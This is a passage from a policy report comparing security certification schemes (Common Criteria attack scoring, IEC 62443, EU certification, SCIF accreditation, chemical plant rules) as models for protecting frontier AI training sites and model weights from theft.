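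Some of the gaps follow from the design of a training site. For example, no security tool can inspect traffic on the accelerator network. Other gaps are in definitions, since existing standards don't treat weights, checkpoints and training runs as distinct things to protect, and the industry has no common names for incidents such as a poisoned checkpoint. Two operators could therefore report the same attack differently, which would make their reports hard for an assessor to compare. Buyers also have little bargaining power to demand better firmware security, because few companies make the key AI hardware.

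The Foundation for American Innovation proposes an overlay on the high baseline of SP 800-53. The drafters would keep the controls that already work, such as rules for locked doors, and translate those that need AI terms, for example by treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system. They would write substitutes for controls that can't work. For example, a control might require staff to inspect traffic inside the network, which isn't possible with the accelerators. The overlay might instead require the operator to isolate the accelerators' network and monitor everything that crosses its edge.

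The study also recommends putting the management network in the most protected class of systems, and writing response plans for stolen weights, poisoned checkpoints and tampered training data. Judging by its title, NIST's new document on incidents during training may cover some of this.

An overlay is quick to write because assessors already know the underlying catalogue. However, it keeps that catalogue's scale, so a site could meet every control in the high baseline without anyone having checked whether those controls would stop an OC5 operation. The SL5 drafters also wrote an overlay, but they chose the attacker first and then looked for controls, and NIST could do the same.

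### Which level to write first

IAPS recommends writing the standard in phases, drawing on interviews and other input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. The first phase would set a baseline of current best practice, and later phases would add levels strong enough to resist attacks by sophisticated states. IAPS names NIST's Computer Security Division as the lead, working with CAISI, the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and industry.

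The argument for starting low is that drafters can copy a baseline from what careful operators already do, whereas some defences against states still need research. IAPS wants the government to fund that research, including through new programmes on AI hardware and physical supply chains at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It singles out chips that leak less information through their emissions. Today's AI chips are probably poorly defended, and outside researchers have trouble checking because the designs are secret.

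IAPS's point about the cost of adding security later is also a reason not to publish the baseline alone first, because companies are building sites now. If only the baseline exists when an architect starts work, the building will be designed to meet the baseline, and the state-level standard may arrive after it is built. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the full baseline together with the state-level requirements for walls, cable routes and other things that are hard to change. The state-level requirements for software could follow. The SL5 drafters chose much the same order when they began with buildings, chips and staff.

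IAPS also argues that companies will tend to spend too little on security if left alone, because they don't suffer all the harm when a theft damages national security or their competitors. Voluntary standards alone don't fix this, and they don't give the government information about what attackers are doing. OpenAI, for example, did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker acted alone. IAPS wants AI companies and governments to share information about incidents and near misses, which a standards body would also need to keep attacker tiers up to date.

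### How guidance becomes a contract term

Private companies may ignore a NIST guideline unless something else, often a government contract, makes it binding. Procurement officials cite the guideline in a purchasing rule or an individual contract, and a company that wants the work agrees to follow it. If the company then falls short, it has broken its contract.

The law firm Wiley gives two precedents in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). Federal purchasing rules and FedRAMP, the approval scheme for cloud services, require contractors to implement SP 800-53. A second guideline, SP 800-161 on supply-chain risk, applies only in specific procurements. The difference resembles the choice between fixed tiers and individual review, because every bidder knows the first requirement in advance, while officials decide purchase by purchase whether to impose the second.

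SP 800-239 isn't ready for either route, because a contract needs requirements and the draft is mostly advice. The later guidelines or the wider framework would be better candidates. Officials would also have to pick a level that some bidders can reach. No company could honestly bid on a contract that required SL5 today, which is another argument for having a baseline.

Another limit of procurement is that it reaches only companies that want to sell to the government, and a contract may cover only the system the government uses. A company could serve federal customers from a well-guarded site and train the same model at a much less secure one. To close that gap, the contract would have to cover every site that has held the model's weights, starting with the training site.

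Wiley, which has helped companies comment on NIST's drafts for almost 20 years, notes that the security measures in the draft discussed in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* emphasise operators more than tenants or model owners. It advises companies to press for flexibility in responsibilities and technical duties. Some flexibility is useful because sites differ so much. But looser wording leaves the assessor to decide more often whether a site has done enough, and two sites with the same certificate could end up with quite different defences.

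## Products certified by the effort needed to attack them

Laboratories that test security products limit an assessor's discretion by scoring how hard each successful attack would be. Whether the product passes depends largely on the score. This method is part of Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying products such as smartcards, firewalls and operating systems. The vendor chooses a level in advance, a laboratory tries to break the product, and a certification body checks the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate.

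### Adding up the difficulty of an attack

Under Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), evaluators rate an attack on five factors and add up the points.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| **Time** | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a fortnight 2, a month 4; each further month adds 3 until the fourth (13), then 2 until the sixth (17); anything longer 19 |
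| **Expertise** | Layman 0, proficient person 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| **Knowledge of the product** | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| **Access** | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none (the attack can't work) |
| **Equipment** | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

"Restricted" knowledge is what a vendor shares with other companies under a confidentiality agreement. "Sensitive" knowledge stays within particular teams, and only a few individuals have "critical" knowledge. Access is "easy" if the attack requires less than a day with the product and fewer than ten samples, and "difficult" if it requires at least a month or a hundred samples. An attacker can buy specialised equipment without much trouble, whereas bespoke equipment is custom-made, controlled or very expensive.

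The total shows which level the product can still claim. The levels run from VAN.1 to VAN.5 (VAN stands for vulnerability analysis).

| Total points | Strength of attacker needed | Highest level the product can still claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | VAN.5 |

The easiest successful attack decides the result. A product that resists a hundred attacks still fails VAN.3 if one attack rated at 13 points succeeds. The level also determines how thoroughly the evaluators search for weaknesses. At the lowest level they mainly search public sources for known weaknesses, while at VAN.4 and VAN.5 they examine all the design evidence using a method planned in advance.

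### One attack, three scores

The first column of points scores a hypothetical attack on an encryption device like those the SL5 draft requires on long-distance links. The attacker buys three of the devices and spends two months measuring how their power use varies as they encrypt. After that, the attacker needs only a few hours with the target device to recover its key. The attack takes one expert, specialised measuring tools, and design documents that the vendor shares with its partners under a confidentiality agreement. Each of the other columns changes a single factor.

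| Factor | Original attack | Work takes one month | Only one team has the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 | **4** | 7 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 3 | **7** |
| Access | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **21** | **18** | **25** |
| **Highest possible level** | VAN.4 | VAN.3 | VAN.5 |

If an AI model halves the attacker's work, the device drops a level even though it hasn't changed. RAND's levels have the same problem when attacks become easier, but here correcting the level takes only a minute of arithmetic.

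In the last column, the vendor reaches the top level by keeping its documents private, but the flaw remains in the device. Common Criteria calls this a residual vulnerability, a known weakness that an attacker of the assumed strength can't exploit. If somebody later published the documents, the score would fall from 25 to 18 and the rating would drop two levels.

The scores are less exact than they look. Common Criteria describes the values as "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators choose intermediate ones, which could easily move an attack from 19 points to 20. In the manual's own example, a layman guesses a short numeric password in about 42 hours, and the attack is given one point. By the manual's table it should get at least two, one for taking more than a day and one for easy access. A one-point error makes no difference this far below the first threshold, but it would change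 the result for an attack scored at 19.

### Levels described in words

Common Criteria grades products, while IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, grades whole installations, such as the computers that run a waterworks. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* lists the IEC 62443 levels, starting at level 0, which has no requirements.

| IEC level | What it protects against |
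|---|---|
| **SL 1** | Casual or accidental violations |
| **SL 2** | Deliberate attacks by simple means, with low resources, generic skills and low motivation |
| **SL 3** | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources, skills specific to control systems and moderate motivation |
| **SL 4** | Sophisticated attacks with extended resources, skills specific to control systems and high motivation |

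IEC and RAND use "SL3" to mean different things, which is confusing. The IEC definitions also contain no numbers. Levels 3 and 4 differ only in whether the attacker's resources are "moderate" or "extended" and in how motivated the attacker is, so an assessor can't test a site against the definitions directly. The assessor can instead check it against a separate part of the standard, which IEC describes as giving detailed technical requirements. As with RAND's benchmarks, someone still has to show that meeting those requirements would stop the attacker.

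The standard is more useful for how it applies the levels. The owner divides an installation into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar risks, then assesses each zone and each connection between zones and sets a target level for each. The levels are fixed, but assigning them requires judgement about the particular site. A training site could set the highest target for the machines that hold the weights and a lower one for the visitors' network.

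IEC 62443 could apply more or less as it is to the industrial control systems that run a data centre's cooling and power. These systems matter for sabotage. Guo and Tomlinson's draft leaves both sabotage and industrial control systems to other work, so NIST could start from the standard for this part of the data centre.

### Who may issue a European certificate

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/881* (2019), usually called the Cybersecurity Act, set up a common framework for certifying products, services and processes at three levels of assurance.

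| Level | Attacks in view | Minimum evaluation | Who may issue the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic** | Known basic risks | Review of technical documents | An accredited assessment body; some schemes also let the vendor declare its own compliance |
| **Substantial** | Known risks, and attackers with limited skills and resources | Check for publicly known flaws, plus tests of the security functions | An accredited assessment body |
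| **High** | State-of-the-art attacks by well-resourced attackers | The same checks, plus penetration testing | A national authority, or an assessment body acting with its approval |

Prighter's *Cybersecurity Certification Framework* reproduces the law's wording for the "high" tier, which refers to "actors with significant skills and resources". The law defines this tier by the type of attacker but leaves "significant" to be defined in each scheme.

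The state is more involved at levels meant to resist stronger attackers. Accredited assessment bodies, often private companies, normally issue certificates at the two lower levels, though a scheme can reserve this task for public bodies. At "high", a national authority either issues the certificate itself or lets an assessment body do so, by approving each certificate individually or by delegating the task in general. A country can therefore use published tiers with or without an official's decision on every case.

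Eurosmart's *The European Cybersecurity Act* (2019), an industry summary, notes that the national authority can both issue and supervise certificates, so it could be checking its own work. The Act requires it to keep the two activities strictly separate. An AI scheme in which one agency both certified and supervised sites would need a similar rule.

The only European scheme in operation by early 2026 was EUCC, which is based on Common Criteria. The EUCC regulation allows two levels: "substantial", which covers VAN.1 and VAN.2, and "high", which covers VAN.3 and up. The imaginary encryption device would therefore count as "high" in all three versions, including the one that a "Moderate" attacker could break. A buyer has to check the VAN level to learn how strong an attacker a "high" product is certified to resist.

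### The stalled cloud scheme

A data centre has more in common with a cloud service than with a smartcard, so the EU's planned cloud certification scheme, EUCS, would be the closest European precedent. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published a draft in December 2020, but the EU still hasn't adopted the scheme. Agence Europe's *Adoption of European Cyber Certification Scheme postponed once again* reports that EUCS came off the agenda of an expert meeting in June 2024 because governments disagreed about sovereignty. Roughly, they disagreed about whether a provider can hold the top certificate if a foreign government could legally order it to hand over data.

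Scoring the difficulty of attacks doesn't help with foreign court orders, because an order takes no special equipment or hacking expertise and the provider's own staff would carry it out. Any AI scheme that covers sites in several countries will have the same problem, since RAND's team mostly assumed that a company's own government was not the attacker.

Eurosmart's *EUCS and the Future of Cloud Certification* (2025) argued that the Act needed new provisions to allow a "High+" level. According to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026), the revision that the European Commission proposed on 20 January 2026 would instead limit certification schemes to technical risks and keep them voluntary unless another EU or national law made them mandatory.

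The European Commission expects work on the cloud scheme to resume, and its proposal would normally give ENISA one year to draft a scheme. One year looks optimistic. CADE's *European Commission prepares overhaul of the EU Cybersecurity Act* reported that one scheme had been adopted since 2019 and that officials considered the process too complex.

The revision would deal with risky suppliers separately from certification. The Commission wanted the power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks, so that the EU could keep suppliers with ties to them out of essential infrastructure. According to *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (Kitson, 2026), member states reportedly dropped this plan in early December 2026 for fear of economic retaliation from China. Regulators would instead judge individual companies, and could still ban their equipment.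 Tiers based on an attacker's resources have a diplomatic advantage, because a standard can describe a team of 1,000 experts with a billion dollars without naming a country.

The argument over foreign suppliers also continues over the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act of June 2026. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that some stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory.

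### Cost, time and certified products that failed

Few good public figures exist on the cost of certification, partly because vendors pay laboratories under private contracts. The laboratory's fee is only part of the cost. *Cybersecurity Act II* (2026), by the employers' federation BusinessEurope, also lists tools and the preparation of evidence that an auditor can check, and says the work depends on the scheme and the level.

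A laboratory can't spend seven months proving that an attack takes more than six, so Common Criteria often lets evaluators estimate the effort instead of carrying out the full attack. A European standard, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (iTeh Standards, 2022), instead fixes the length of the evaluation in advance. It defines the evaluators' skills and estimates the work for each task. The vendor knows when the result will come, which would suit a company that builds a cluster in four months, but the evaluators may run out of time before they find an important flaw.

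The rules change slowly too. The current edition of Common Criteria dates from November 2022, but atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024) shows that, until the end of 2027, laboratories may still start evaluations against some requirements written for the old edition. Common Criteria's *Errata / Interpretation for CC:2022* (2025), which lists corrections to the new edition, is 263 pages long.

Certified products sometimes turn out to be broken. In 2017 a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic announced that a code library in certified chips from Infineon, a German manufacturer, had been generating weak encryption keys. For a common key length, anyone could calculate the private key from the public one with up to about $40,000 of rented computing, which is well within a criminal gang's budget. Estonia had to suspend the digital functions of about 760,000 identity cards.

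In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab reported a different flaw in Infineon's code. It had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest level. This flaw was less dangerous than the earlier one because an attacker needs to get hold of the device. If laboratories can miss the same mistake in about 80 evaluations, another evaluation adds little assurance, presumably because they look for similar things in similar ways.

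These two famous cases show that the score only covers attacks somebody has thought of. The Swedish certification body CSEC acknowledges in *Scheme Note 22* that evaluators typically won't recognise a flaw that takes a very strong attacker to exploit. Two cases don't give a failure rate, though, and many certified products have no publicly known break.

### Scoring an attack on a training site

The scale's top rating, "Beyond High", starts at only 25 points. An attack reaches it by needing four months of work (13 points), experts in several fields (8) and specialised equipment (4). A product with a weakness this hard to exploit can still hold the top certificate, VAN.5. Yet RAND's OC3 attacker, a criminal group of ten professionals with several months and $1 million, could plausibly carry out the attack. A VAN.5 certificate therefore doesn't show that a product can withstand a moderate-effort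 attacker, let alone a state.

Above 25 points, the scale hardly distinguishes between attackers. An attack scores 19 points for time whether it takes seven months or five years, and 8 for expertise whether it needs two specialists or a thousand. Money and legal powers don't count directly. A standards body could easily add higher bands, but it would need evaluators who know what a leading intelligence service can do, and those people mostly work for governments.

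The scale also works poorly for insiders. Secret design knowledge can add as many as 11 points because an outsider would struggle to get it, but an engineer on the right team already has it. Attacking the version of the encryption device that scores 25 would take a member of its design team only 18 points' worth of effort. A certificate for a training site would need separate scores for outsiders and insiders.

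Stealing weights also usually takes several steps. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure chips and devices, notes that the scoring method doesn't really consider attacks in several parts. Adding the scores of the steps would overstate a site's security. Suppose a thief has to break two systems one after the other, and each takes two months, an expert and specialised equipment. Each step scores 17 points, so the sum is 34. But if the same expert uses the same equipment for both, the whole attack takes four months and scores only 23 points (13 for the time, 6 for the expert and 4 for the equipment). The site would fail the top level, although the sum put it far above the threshold.

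A product certificate covers one version in one configuration, so this kind of certification assumes that the product does not change. That works fairly well for smartcards, which GlobalPlatform notes are often hard or impossible to update, but less well for connected devices that get regular patches. After each patch, the customer may have to choose between a certified version with a known vulnerability and a patched version without a certificate.

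A training site is a much more extreme case, because a two-year certificate would span about 100 versions if the site changed every week. Evidence about products already goes out of date in less than two years. Under CSEC's *Scheme Note 22* (2020), evaluators should search the public databases of flaws again if 30 days pass between their assessment and the final report. In those 30 days, a training site that changes weekly would have changed about four times.

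One remedy is to certify how a site makes changes as well as the site itself. Common Criteria already does some of this, because evaluators can inspect where and how a vendor develops its product. An AI scheme could list the changes an operator may make freely, such as swapping a failed accelerator for an identical one, and those that need a new inspection, such as adding a building. But evaluators have no points table for inspecting premises, so they rely on individual judgement even within a scheme of fixed tiers. In the manual's sample checklist, they ask whether a fence is strong and high enough to prevent easy intrusion, and record that they considered it "sufficiently strong and high".

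A better remedy may be to keep the security-critical parts small and rarely changed, and to certify those as products. Researchers could then rewrite their training code every day, as long as it can't affect the certified parts. Encryption devices, key stores and the hardware that limits how fast data can leave are obvious candidates. Laboratories already adapt the scoring to different kinds of equipment, and ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) does so for one kind, so adapting it to these parts would follow existing practice.

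The outbound limit also fits an existing Common Criteria rule. Under this rule, access counts as "none", and the attack as impossible, if the attacker needs longer than the secret stays valuable. The manual's example is an attack that takes two weeks on a key that changes every week. If copying the weights through the link takes five years and the model is out of date in two, theft by that route would also count as impossible, however many experts the attacker employs. The evaluators would still have to score the ways around the link, starting with someone carrying the weights out on a disk.

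## Government secure rooms, approved one site at a time

The SL5 draft takes its building rules from the US government's sensitive compartmented information facilities, or SCIFs. Sensitive compartmented information is intelligence so closely tied to the government's sources and methods that officials may store, read or discuss it only in a SCIF. A SCIF can be one office, a whole building or part of a submarine. The federal government has more than 10,000 SCIFs, according to *Federal Real Property* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO.

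An official approves each SCIF individually, so the procedure gives a fairly good idea of what case-by-case certification of AI sites would involve. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, sets uniform security requirements, mainly in *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), better known as Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705. Officials decide how the requirements apply to a particular room.

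### One room from start to finish

Suppose a company in Virginia wins a contract to analyse satellite images for an intelligence agency, and wants to turn half a floor of its offices into a SCIF. Under ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), planning starts when an accrediting official at an agency agrees to sponsor the project, so the company can't build the room first and apply later. An AI company that trains models only for its own business would have no sponsor, so an AI scheme would need to let companies apply without one.

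The official makes sure the planners compare the likely threats with the room's weaknesses and choose measures that reduce the risk to an acceptable level at an acceptable cost. They also decide how people will use the room, including whether staff must lock all secret material in approved containers ("closed storage") or may leave it out ("open storage").

The next step is a construction security plan, which covers matters such as who may enter the building site and how to protect the drawings. The official must approve this plan, the design concept and the final design before work starts. These early approvals partly fix a weakness of individual review, because the company hears most objections while they still cost little to fix.

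A specialist in emanations also reviews the design and recommends any shielding. The Society of American Military Engineers (2024) describes this specialist as a government employee who gives the final direction on such measures. The review comes early because adding shielding to a finished room costs much more.

The builders must be American companies using US citizens or permanent residents, unless the official approves extra precautions for anyone else. A site security manager inspects the work regularly and reports any departure from the plan to the official within three business days. This is manageable for half a floor, but it would take a large team at Abilene, where about 3,000 people were on site at once.

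When the room is ready, the official or a deputy inspects it. ODNI's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2010) also requires a review of the paperwork, including a checklist of the room's features, the operating procedures and the emergency plans. The emanations specialist verifies the countermeasures, and the official may order a search for hidden listening devices. Because the standard doesn't require anyone to try to break in, the inspection gives good evidence that the room follows the rules but only indirect evidence that it would stop a foreign intelligence service.

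If the room is approved, the company receives a letter of accreditation. The letter identifies the room and its type, gives the date, confirms that the room meets the standards and lists any exceptions. It doesn't have to name an attacker or an expiry date. The agency re-evaluates the room periodically, depending on the sensitivity of the work, the threat, changes to the room and its past record. The room needs a new accreditation after a major modification, or if the threat or the sensitivity of the work changes.

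This approach would suit AI sites better than a fixed term in one respect, because a new building would trigger a new review straight away. But accreditation covers the room rather than the software running in it, and most weekly changes at a training site are in software.

### Where judgement comes in

Officials can trade one protection for another. If a SCIF is inside a compound whose guards would probably notice intruders before they reached the room, officials can accept lighter construction and a slower response to alarms. The standards call this outer protection "security in depth" and require it abroad but not in the United States. A data centre campus with a guarded fence would probably qualify, so an official might relax the five-minute alarm response in the SL5 draft.

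Officials have less freedom abroad, where the State Department rates the threat of technical spying by city and the rating decides some of the rules. Where the threat is low or medium, a SCIF may use open storage if it operates around the clock or is in a building that cleared Americans staff day and night. Where the threat is high or critical, a senior official has to approve open storage case by case. An AI scheme could likewise set fixed rules for ordinary locations and review dangerous ones individually.

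A room that can't meet a requirement needs a waiver. The accrediting official's request must explain which alternatives the agency considered, what risk remains and when the room will comply. An agency also needs a waiver to demand more than the standard, which discourages it from adding expensive extras out of habit. Only the agency's head or one senior official may grant waivers. The accrediting official can't fill that role, because they may have worked with a company for a year and want the project finished, and shouldn't be able to excuse its shortcomings alone.

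In practice, officials may use less judgement than the rules allow. *Imperatives for Meeting Risk Management and Efficiencies Goals for Industry Classified Facilities*, by Spangler and Adler, argues that agencies now mostly check rooms against the list without properly assessing the risk, which overprotects some rooms and may underprotect others. Spangler and Adler have both worked in government security for decades, but they give no data. Their claim is plausible because an official is far more likely to get into trouble for a leak than for unnecessary shielding.

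The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a related complaint from an industry representative in March 2026. The representative said that a tool the government was developing to assess emanations risk was on course to label every case "high risk". Officials would then review each site separately but give them all the same answer, so companies would face the delays of individual review without its flexibility.

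### Using one approval twice

Individual decisions would be wasteful if every agency had to repeat them. ICD 705 therefore requires agencies to accept each other's accreditations of SCIFs that have no waivers. If a second agency wants to use the Virginia company's room, it signs an agreement with the first, which normally stays in charge of the room's security. The second agency has to accept the existing approval for the same kind of use, but if it needs open storage and the room has only closed storage, it normally pays for the upgrade.

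A room with a waiver for a requirement it can't meet loses this automatic acceptance. Other agencies may still use it, but they don't have to accept a risk that someone else agreed to. This rule is probably the most useful idea in ICD 705 for certifying AI data centres. A site that fully met a published standard could get a certificate that every agency and customer accepts. If it needed exceptions, its certificate could be valid only for whoever had agreed to them. Operators could still ask for exceptions, but they would have a good reason to avoid needing them.

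Reciprocity works less well in practice. Spangler and Adler report that agencies tend to distrust each other's approvals and treat sharing as a favour that others must request, even though contractors own many of the rooms. Agencies also have trouble finding rooms to share. GAO found that ODNI's central database of SCIFs was incomplete, although agencies are supposed to report a new SCIF within 30 days. The agencies keep their own records in separate systems, one of which is a Microsoft Access database.

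Congress responded to this duplication in a December 2025 law, which gives the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to plan a shared system for tracking accreditations (text from the Senate Intelligence Committee, 2025). The plan must include a way for companies to track their own applications, which suggests that they find this hard today.

A pilot programme comes closer to certification in advance. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, it lets small defence contractors and universities do secret and top-secret work on a service provider's systems instead of building their own facilities. An AI developer could similarly rent space at a site that already had the right certificate.

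### Time, cost and changing rules

The industry representative at the March meeting put accreditation at 12 to 18 months. Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025), in *Leasing SCIF Space*, give the same range and expect it to lengthen as demand grows. Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) gives 12 to 24 months or longer for planning, construction and accreditation together. The ranges probably overlap because the official is involved from the start, so much of the accreditation happens during design and construction. All these figures come from people who use SCIFs or advise those who do, not from official statistics.

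A review that long would badly delay a cluster built as fast as xAI's first Colossus. At a site like Abilene, with a two-year schedule, it could run alongside construction and might cause little delay. The government approves contractors' classified computer systems separately, and the office that does most of this work took 64 days on average. A training site would need both approvals, since a secure room can still contain badly protected computers.

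A public figure for the backlog of SCIF accreditations is hard to find, but there is evidence that a neighbouring programme is short of inspectors. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which checks how contractors protect classified information, carries out less than 40% of its required inspections. An AI scheme that relied on regular re-inspection could easily have the same problem. It would cover far fewer sites, but each would be much larger and would need inspectors who understand AI hardware.

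Public information on cost is also vague. The Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) puts the cost of a compliant room at several times that of ordinary office space. Spangler and Adler estimate that the extra building work across the government could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, or even billions. The law of December 2025 also requires each intelligence agency to estimate its remaining compliance costs, but the estimates go to congressional committees rather than the public.

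Part of the cost comes from changes in the rules. ICD 705 originally let existing SCIFs keep operating under the standards in force when they were last accredited. According to the Security Industry Association, a January 2025 memo then required all SCIFs in the United States to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. Companies spent much of 2025 deciding which rooms to upgrade. On 4 May 2026, the government withdrew the requirement for compliance plans. Cushman & Wakefield expects individual programmes and sponsors to set the timing instead.

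Specialists disagree about whether the rules have changed. Stolley and colleagues describe a 2025 overhaul of ICD 705 that would require many existing SCIFs to be rebuilt with better shielding. Cushman & Wakefield reports that the old version is still in force and that a revision is coming. Cushman & Wakefield's account is more recent and more likely to be right, since the version it names is the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021).

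Whoever certifies AI sites would face the same choice between letting old sites keep their certificates and making them rebuild. Letting them keep their certificates protects the operators' investment, but two sites with the same certificate may then have quite different defences. Putting the version of the standard on each certificate would at least make the difference visible.

### When the company approves itself

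Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft keeps the SCIF construction rules but lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the site. Under ICD 705, the site security manager reports violations to the accrediting official. If a company gave both jobs to one person, nobody else would receive those reports. The draft also doesn't appear to name anyone to grant waivers or to replace the government's emanations specialist.

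The company may also have a say in the requirements. The draft applies only part of ICD 705, and which part depends on whether the main worry is theft of weights and encryption keys or also includes sabotage, rogue models and stolen methods. Soundproofing, for instance, matters a great deal if researchers discuss secret methods in the room, but does almost nothing to protect weights. If the security chief makes this choice, one person could pick the threats, decide which rules follow and then approve the site.

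There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. Intelligence agencies also accredit SCIFs that they run themselves. In both cases the owner of the secrets decides whether a room is safe enough to hold them, and loses a lot if that decision is wrong. A security chief also knows the site better than a visiting official would. No government body accredits private AI sites today, so a draft that required an official's signature would be unusable. The Task Force also wants companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of choosing to, which a review of 12 to 18 months would rule out unless it started well in advance.

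The comparison with intelligence agencies fails because an AI company has less reason to guard against harm to the country. An agency exists to protect national security, while a company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals its model but the whole cost of a delayed training run. The company's security chief usually answers to executives who want the run to start. An honest chief may still refuse, but outsiders would struggle to tell a careful approval from a hurried one.

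The company also loses access to what the government knows. An agency can draw on secret intelligence about how foreign services break into buildings, and on its experience with many other sites. A company's security chief may have worked in government, but what they learned there soon goes out of date. The loss of access matters most for emanations, because much of the expertise is in the intelligence agencies.

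Reciprocity would suffer too, because agencies already distrust each other's approvals and would have even less reason to accept one that a company had given itself. Even if a self-accredited SL5 site were excellent, a government customer would probably want to inspect it again.

Since January 2026, the US government has let contractors approve their own open storage areas if they follow DCSA's procedures. These rooms hold classified information that doesn't need a SCIF, so the stakes are lower. The government writes the procedures, whereas a company using the SL5 draft would answer to nobody outside the company. Self-approval also depends on later inspections, and DCSA is far behind on those. It is too early to know how well the change has worked.

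A company could recover some of the lost independence without waiting for a government scheme. It could follow ICD 705 by giving the power to grant waivers to someone other than the person who accredits the site, preferably a board member or an outside expert with no stake in the schedule. It could also show customers the full list of waivers. When an AI developer rents a building, its own security chief could accredit the landlord's work, much as an agency accredits a contractor's room, although this would be a check on the landlord and not on the developer.

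### AI705

The SL5 drafters acknowledge that SCIF rules don't fully fit AI, and suggest in their draft that SL5 may need an updated ICD 705, along with overlays for AI data centres and for the secure rooms where staff work. Luis Cosio, one of the drafters, was scheduled to speak on "AI705" at a NIST workshop on 23 July 2026. The talk's title describes an overlay on ICD 705 for frontier AI data centres, covering work areas secure against state attackers and protection against emanations.

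The Task Force doesn't appear to have published the overlay, so its requirements are unknown. The title doesn't mention accreditation, so AI705 may leave the security chief in charge of that decision. The government is about to revise the standard that AI705 builds on, and the drafters may then have to redo parts of the overlay.

An overlay could fix some practical problems fairly easily. "Open storage" is an awkward category for a cluster that runs day and night, so AI705 could define a room type for machines that hold secrets but have few people around them. It could also specify which changes count as a major modification. Replacing a failed accelerator with an identical one shouldn't require a new accreditation, but filling the hall with a new generation of chips probably should, because different hardware may leak different signals.

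## Chemical plants, where one law offered both routes

From 2015 to 2023, many American chemical plants could get their security approved either by writing their own plan for officials to judge or by adopting a fixed list of measures that the government had published. Almost all wrote their own plans, though the fixed list came too late to be a real option for most of them.

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards offered both routes. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the programme in 2007 to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or releasing them on site. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied it and six other compliance regimes for lessons about AI.

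### From a list of chemicals to an approved plan

The rules listed 322 chemicals and set a threshold quantity for each. The threshold was 10,000 pounds for butane, which is flammable, and 15 pounds for oxygen difluoride, which a thief could turn into a weapon. Any site that reached a threshold, including some food factories, universities and warehouses, had to report its chemicals to DHS through a website.

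DHS used these reports to pick out the high-risk plants, about 4,400 of the 40,000 that had reported by January 2013. Each high-risk plant then assessed its own weak points, and DHS put it in one of four tiers, with tier 1 for the highest risk. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) lists 117 plants in tier 1, 406 in tier 2, 1,040 in tier 3 and 1,932 in tier 4. The rest were still waiting for a final tier.

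A plant with a final tier wrote a site security plan explaining how it would meet 18 performance standards, which covered areas such as the perimeter, access control, cybersecurity and background checks. The standards set the required results, and the plant chose the methods. DHS reviewed the plan on paper, sent inspectors to check that it fitted the site, and approved it if satisfied. Inspectors later checked whether the plant had done what it promised. A plant that ignored an order to fix a violation risked closure or a fine of up to $25,000 a day.

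The tiers measured harm, mainly the number of people an attack could kill or injure. They didn't describe an attacker, so approving a tier 1 plant's plan didn't certify that the plant was secure against a group of any particular size. GAO also found that DHS ignored the likelihood of an attack for about 90% of the plants and, for all of them, how easily an attack would succeed. Leaving out a plant's existing defences is easier to justify than GAO suggests. If a tier sets how much protection a plant needs, building a good fence shouldn't move the plant down a tier, because the owner might then be free to remove the fence. DHS nevertheless revised its method in 2016 to consider harm, the likelihood of an attack and how easily it would succeed.

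The tiers also depended on what plants reported about themselves. Plants with toxic chemicals had to work out how far away a poisonous cloud could cause serious injury, and GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015) estimates that at least 44% of them got the distance wrong. One plant reported 0.9 miles when the correct figure was at least 2.4. Most of these errors probably didn't change a plant's category. GAO's best estimate was that DHS had put 85 plants in the wrong one, but the sample was small and the true number could have been from 2 to 543. DHS later began calculating the risk itself, according to the news site HSToday. A scheme that graded AI sites by how dangerous their models are would have a similar problem if it relied on the developer's own estimate.

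### The backlog

The individual reviews started slowly. In November 2011, more than four years after DHS published the rules, the programme's director wrote in an internal memo that the programme had not yet approved any plans.

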